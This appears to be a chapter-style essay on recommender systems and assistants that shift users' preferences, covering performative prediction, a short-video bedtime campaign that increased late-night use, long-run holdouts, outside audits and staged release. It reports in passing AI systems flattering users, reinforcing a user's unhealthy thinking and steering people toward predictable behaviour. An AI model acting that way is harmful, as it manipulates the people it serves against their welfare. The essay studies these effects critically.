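In Carroll and colleagues' therapy example, which concerns the initial objective, a chatbot learns its reward from a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. It then encourages those patterns, even if he was about to question them. Relearning the reward later may not help, because by then he may want to stay as he is.

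*Constructive Alignment* suggests comparison with a human tutor as a possible baseline for education, and comparison with a therapist is a natural extension. Such comparisons allow useful change without requiring a theory of which preferences are best, but they work only where people already agree on what good practice looks like. Teachers and therapists have training and professional rules, whereas no one has established how much a good video feed should change a person.

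Changing an adult's preferences in therapy is easier to justify than changing a child's at school, because the adult has usually asked for help in changing. *Constructive Alignment* notes that many societies deliberately teach children values such as fairness and tolerance, an idea it traces to Aristotle. Parents and voters have some say in how schools do this but much less in what a recommender system teaches, so a company can't defend changing its users' preferences merely by pointing out that schools change people too.

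### How natural is the baseline?

Several of these standards compare how a person develops with the system to how she would have developed without it. A common objection is that her development without the system would be no more natural. Without one company's feed, advertisers, relatives, employers and other companies' feeds would still influence her, so an objective that protects the "natural" course of her preferences protects their influence.

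Some of that influence may be unjust. Carroll and colleagues refer to the philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), which discusses adaptive preferences, in which people unintentionally stop wanting something they can't have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. A woman whose town never offered her any training may sincerely say that she doesn't want it. If an assistant mentioned a course and she became interested, the assistant would have induced a shift in her preferences, which would count against it under a strict limit on such shifts.

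*Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that unequal power shapes preferences, citing feminist and critical race scholarship on what people want from work and how readily they obey or stand up for themselves. The paper argues that comparing people with how they would be without intervention is suitable for limiting manipulation, but not where existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. In those cases, a system may have to intervene to protect a person's agency.

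Random recommendations are no better as a moral standard, though they are a useful baseline to compute. In the 2022 simulation, they drew users' tastes towards one point on the circle, which was no better for the users than any other. A random feed also depends on the catalogue, so a company that bought thousands of cycling videos would change the "natural" tastes against which it judged its own recommender.

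A company needs a baseline to measure how much it has changed someone's preferences, but whether the change is good must be judged separately. A large change may be an excellent education, and a small one may be enough to send someone back to gambling. The judgement may depend on the person's meta-preferences, how she came to change, and how her life goes afterwards.

### Help without a theory

Carroll and colleagues find fault with all eight objectives but remain cautiously optimistic. They note that people have no agreed theory of how to help someone whose preferences will change, yet generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways. They compare this with combining the preferences of different people, where mathematicians have proved that no method has every desirable property. Groups still make decisions using imperfect methods. Similarly, an assistant might only need to make acceptable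 trade-offs rather than optimal ones.

This is a good reason to think that designers can start building before they solve the philosophical problem. It also suggests what acceptable help might look like. A friend who heard about Derek's ambition would probably ask why he had never pursued it, and might suggest an evening class before he gave up his job, so that he could find out whether he liked the life while it was still easy to go back. An assistant could do the same without knowing in advance which version of Derek was right.

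The comparison with friends has limits, though. A friend's influence competes with that of many other people, and her mistakes affect only a few. An assistant with hundreds of millions of users applies much the same judgement to all of them, including those it suits badly. A friend would also see Derek again in a month, notice if he was miserable, and change her advice. And friends don't usually earn more when someone comes to depend on them. Carroll and colleagues stress that the difficulties they describe arise even for designers who care only about users' welfare, and that commercial pressure is a further reason for concern.

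## Effects that appear only after release

A company gets new information once people are using its system, but by then the system may have changed the wants the company was trying to predict. A forecast can therefore fit all the data from before release and still turn out wrong.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a video service predicts how many cycling films its average customer will watch each month, and promotes cycling films according to the prediction. In this invented example, average demand is 1 film plus half of the last prediction. Before launch the prediction is 0, so demand is 1, and a model trained on that data predicts 1. The resulting promotion raises demand to 1.5. After retraining, the model predicts 1.5 and demand rises to 1.75. With repeated retraining, the predictions settle at 2, twice the figure in the pre-launch data, although that data was accurate.

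The outcome depends on the coefficient, which is how much demand changes when the last prediction rises by 1.

| Coefficient | Successive predictions after 0 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88 | Settles at 2 |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | Keeps growing |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63 | Settles at about 0.67 |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | Alternates for ever |

A negative coefficient describes a prediction that defeats itself, as when drivers avoid a road because an app expects it to be busy.

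Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced this problem to machine learning in 2020 under the name "performative prediction". Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain in *Performative Prediction* that the standard theory had assumed that models could not affect the source of the data. In the new framework, the data come from a distribution D(θ), which changes with the model's parameters θ. The auto-induced distributional shift described by Krueger and colleagues is a change of this kind.

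Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles on a single model if ε < γ/β. ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the model, β limits how much a shift in the data can alter the slope of the training error, and γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around the best model. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the final model by εβ/γ or less. In the film example, if training minimises squared error, γ equals β and ε is the size of the coefficient, so retraining settles if the coefficient is between −1 and 1. With a coefficient of 0.5, the distance from the final value of 2 halves each round, from 2 to 1, 0.5 and 0.25.

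Changing the retraining method can help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training on data from earlier versions as well as the latest one settles in a broader class of problems. The last row of the table gives an example. After predicting 0 and then 1, the service has seen demand of 1 and then 0. Training on both gives a prediction of 0.5, which produces a demand of exactly 0.5. This method would not help the service with a coefficient of 1.2, because each of that service's predictions pushes demand further up.

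The theorem is of limited use before release, since ε depends on how people respond to models they have not yet encountered.

### A stable prediction may not be the best one

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so turn out wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true, provided the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. If both are measured on a scale from 0 to 1, the outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal for at least one forecast in that range.

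A forecast that comes true may still be a poor choice. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) distinguishes two goals. A model is *stable* if no other model would do better on the data the first model produces. It is *optimal* if no other model has lower error when each is tested on the data it produces itself.

Suppose that customers' viewing also becomes more erratic as the service promotes cycling, with a variance equal to half the prediction. For a prediction p, the average squared error is then (1 − p/2)² + p/2. Retraining still leads to a prediction of 2, which has an error of 1. A prediction of 1 is too low, since customers then watch 1.5 films on average, but its error is only 0.75 because their viewing varies less.

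Engineers at the service would have trouble discovering this. If they tested a prediction of 1 on their current data, its error would be 2, twice that of the model already in use, so they would reject it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces never contradict it. Finding the optimal model usually requires learning how the data would change under many different models. When the data come from people, this may mean trying those models on them.

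Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also distinguish two ways of predicting well, *learning* (fitting people as they are now) and *steering* (moving them towards behaviour that is easier to predict). The improvement from 1 to 0.75 comes from steering. An "optimal" model therefore minimises the company's error, whether or not customers benefit. A stable model doesn't guarantee their welfare either, because its predictions may stop changing only after people's tastes have shifted a lot.

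### Delay, scale and other systems

People take time to change, but the basic theory assumes that releasing the same model always produces the same data. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) separates the short-term effect measured during an experiment from the effect once a product has fully launched and users have adjusted to it. Suppose demand for cycling films starts at 1, and a first prediction of 1 would eventually raise it to 1.5. If demand moved only a tenth of the remaining distance each month, it would reach 1.05 after one month, so a one-month trial would detect a tenth of the eventual change.

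Some effects also depend on how many people use a system. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that sends drivers leaving a concert down a small country road. Suppose, using invented figures, that the main road takes 30 minutes and the small one takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 100 cars. In a trial with 100 drivers, the app saves each of them 9 minutes. If 2,000 drivers follow the same advice, the small road takes 40 minutes.

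People may also learn what a system rewards. Bank customers may change how they make payments so that a credit model rates them as safer, and the patterns in the bank's old records then stop holding. People who make videos or write posts adapt too, which a trial on a few users can't capture. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) acknowledge a similar gap in Google's experiments, since assigning users to groups at random isn't suited to measuring how advertisers or publishers will react.

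Several systems can act on one person at once. Suppose a customer's demand is 1 plus 0.6 times the sum of two video services' last predictions. With only one service, demand would settle at 2.5. With both, the combined coefficient is 1.2, so if both predictions start at 0 and the services retrain at the same pace, demand follows the runaway sequence in the table. Neither company would find this by testing its own system while the other's stayed fixed.

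Finally, the system keeps changing after release. If engineers updated a feed every week and each update raised the time people spend on it by 1%, people would be spending 68% more time on it after a year. A test that can only detect differences of 2% or more would usually miss each increase, and no single comparison would show why the total had grown.

### A bedtime campaign that kept people up

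In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to reduce late-night use with clips, mostly under 30 seconds long, in which 28 celebrities gave viewers a friendly reminder that it was late and time to sleep. The company also wanted to show that it cared about its users, and it recognised that people who lost sleep might eventually lose interest in the app. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that the campaign did not work as intended.

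From 29 April to 6 May, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to the clips' ranking scores for a random 10% of users. The bonus ended for each user once a clip appeared in her feed. Since a typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, the campaign directly changed very little of what anyone saw. The researchers compared 100,000 users eligible for the bonus with 100,000 who were not. About 18% of the first group and 2% of the second received a clip.

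During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% *higher* in the group with the bonus, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include the large majority who never received a clip. If the bonus affected only people who received a clip because of it, their late-night use nearly doubled. In the first week after the campaign, late-night use was 6.9% higher, and in the eighth it was 3.6% higher. Total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks, though some of those weekly differences were only borderline significant.

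The researchers attribute this effect to what the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have liked, and because it rarely showed them any, it collected little evidence of its mistake. When those people watched the clips, the system got that evidence, revised its estimate of what they enjoyed, and kept using the new estimate after the bonus ended.

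The paper's mathematical model shows why ordinary use might never correct the mistake. A user's ideal share of some category is θ, her feed's actual share is λ, and in the simplest version the amount she watches is 1 − (θ − λ)². Because changing the feed has a cost, the platform does so only if the expected gain is large enough. Suppose λ is 0.5, the true θ is 0.9, and the expected gain must exceed 0.01. If routine data move the platform's estimate of θ to 0.55, the expected gain is 0.05², or 0.0025, and the feed stays the same. If the campaign moves the estimate to 0.85, the expected gain is about 0.12, and the platform raises λ to 0.85. The amount she watches then rises from 0.84 to almost 1, while her viewing of everything else falls from 0.42 to 0.15.

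Changes in real feeds fit this account. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and anime's was 2.5% higher. Books lost 2.4% of their share. Categories that had often appeared in the feeds of celebrity fans tended to gain the most. The bonus did not apply to live streams, and viewing of them stayed the same. This counts against the idea that the celebrities simply made people fonder of the whole app.

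The evidence that the campaign raised use is much stronger than the evidence about why it did. The researchers randomised who was eligible for the bonus, but not whether the recommender could learn from the response. If a clip led someone to stay up and spend the extra time on gaming videos, her feed would fill with games even if her own habits had changed first. The platform could have separated the effect of changed habits from the effect of the recommender's learning by switching off the learning for half of the group. The researchers also expected the largest response from people whose feeds had contained a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

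The experiment also does not establish what the campaign would have done if everyone had received it. The recommender pools data from all its users, so the control group's feeds may have shifted too, which would make the measured effect too small. The researchers recorded app use, not sleep or well-being.

The campaign's clips also served as training data, so someone predicting its effects could have missed the result even with a good answer to the natural question of how viewers respond to a celebrity telling them to sleep.

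### Long-run comparisons

A company can detect slow changes with a long-run holdout, a random group of users it keeps on the old version for months or years. This would reveal the 68% increase that weekly comparisons missed. However, the company has to maintain two systems, and people in the holdout still see posts from others who have adapted to the new one.

A holdout group behaves differently from everyone else because the versions show people different things and because the people themselves may have changed. Researchers at Google separated these effects in a study of how users learn to ignore advertisements. They gave two groups different versions of the search page for several months, then gave both groups the same version. Any remaining difference in how often people clicked on advertisements had to come from their earlier experience.

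This design can measure the effect of past exposure only after the experiment ends, so Hohnhold and colleagues added another group. Each day they drew a fresh random sample from users who normally saw the old version and showed them the new one for that day. Comparing this sample with people who had used the new version all along shows that effect while it is still developing. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, along roughly exponential curves.

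A short test might have favoured more advertisements, because people had not yet learned to ignore them. Using the long-term results, Google cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. The company also built models to predict such effects without waiting. But each study usually took about three months and yielded a single data point, and the effects of changing the page's design were much harder to predict than those of changing the advertisements.

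The method is harder to apply to a feed personalized from each user's history. After the bedtime campaign, both groups had the same ranking rule again, much as in Google's final comparison. Their feeds still differed, apparently because the recommender had learned different things about them. To isolate a change in the users, the platform would have had to show both groups the same list of videos. Even then, a difference in clicks could come from what users believe rather than what they want. For example, a person who ignores advertisements may have learned that they are rarely useful.

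Assistants need other measures, since their effects may show up in how people think or whom they turn to. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Long-term Measurements* (2026) that most safety tests examine a single conversation. A user who mentions depressive thoughts once may be in a very different position from one who mentions them increasingly often over several months. The researchers recommend using established psychological questionnaires on subjects such as loneliness, dependence and values, and repeating them as people continue to use a chatbot.

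A program could also estimate such traits from users' messages, so a company could notice a problem as it develops. Mitchell and colleagues warn that these estimates can be poor unless researchers validate them carefully. In the longer trials they describe, people who know that researchers are reading their conversations may behave differently from ordinary users. Researchers would also need a comparison group to interpret a worsening trend, since some people turn to a chatbot because their lives are already getting worse.

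### Audits from outside

Companies don't have to publish any of this. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes platforms' own experiments as typically undisclosed and impossible for others to reproduce. Outsiders can rarely change a closed platform's software or see its records.

Researchers outside a platform can study its algorithm by opening accounts. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days spanning the end of the 2024 US election campaign. A language model controlled each account, following one of 14 profiles that combined demographic facts with a political outlook. The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The algorithmic feed showed more toxic, polarising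 and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. It did not show significantly more left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning accounts.

The design also tested how X responds to personal details. Accounts with the same profile followed the same instructions but displayed a different age, gender or location. These details made little difference on average across all profiles, but they mattered for some profiles, sometimes in opposite directions. An audit that reported only averages would have missed these effects.

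Because each account's profile stays fixed, Morosini and colleagues can attribute differences in the feed to the platform. But they can't use the accounts to detect a preference shift, because nothing the accounts see changes what they like. Audits of this kind measure exposure, so regulators can use them to learn that a feed has started promoting something, perhaps long before the company mentions it. Finding out how this affects people requires studying real users.

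Outsiders can run such experiments on open platforms. On Bluesky, for example, researchers can build their own feed or moderation service and test it on real users without the company's permission. The results would apply to the researchers' feed and the people who chose to use it, and might not carry over to X or TikTok.

### Why rollback may not restore users

When monitoring reveals a problem, a company can roll back the system to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after its GPT-4o update. Rollback would work perfectly in the original film example. Demand there depends only on the last prediction, so it would return to 1 if the service set its prediction back to 0. But if customers lost only a tenth of their remaining extra demand each month, more than half of it would still be there after six months.

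The old software may also use new records. If engineers restore last year's ranking program and let it use last month's clicks, its recommendations will reflect habits that the newer version helped to form. Deleting those clicks would prevent this, but it would also remove evidence of tastes that people had acquired for other reasons. The follows that X's algorithm had encouraged would remain unless the company deleted them too.

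Other consequences lie outside the system, so restoring an earlier model doesn't reverse them. If a woman stopped speaking to her sister on an assistant's advice, the rollback won't repair their relationship. The rollback may itself be painful for someone attached to a companion chatbot. To tell whether people have returned to where they would otherwise have been, the company needs a holdout group that never received the new version.

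### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma of control. He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling quote the other half of the dilemma in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*: "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow".

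Engineers can change almost anything about a new assistant in its first month, but nobody has yet used it for a full year. By the time somebody has, it may be harder to change because people rely on it at work, other companies have built products on it, and its maker depends on the income.

The usual response to this dilemma is to release a system in stages and keep each stage reversible. A company might begin with 1% of its users, check the results, and continue to 5%, 25% and then everyone. This eases the dilemma because the company learns from real use while most people still have the old version. It also makes rare harms easier to detect. For a product with 500 million users, the first stage would include 5 million, far more than a typical trial before release.

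Staging works best for harms that appear quickly and end when the system does. If a harm takes a year to develop, the company has to wait a year at each stage, so four stages would take four years. Few companies would wait that long while their competitors released new models. Effects that depend on scale, like the traffic jam on the country road, may not appear when only 1% of users have the new version. If a harm is lasting, stopping the release protects only those who have not yet received that version. A lasting harm to 1 user in 10,000 would already have reached 500 people in the first stage. Staging also requires somebody to be willing to stop the release even if the first users are pleased, as they were with the GPT-4o update.

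Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he favoured decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect his remedies, which include keeping several options open and preventing a technology from becoming entrenched. They add that knowledge about similar decisions can help people avoid big mistakes even when they know little about the technology. For example, a company that can't know how its new assistant will affect someone after five years can still know that training on approval has produced flattery before. It can also store what the assistant learns about each user separately, so that engineers can delete it.

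Genus and Stirling also call for more attention to accountability. In a staged release, the company usually decides who goes first, what to measure and when to stop, and the people in the first stage may never find out they were in it.
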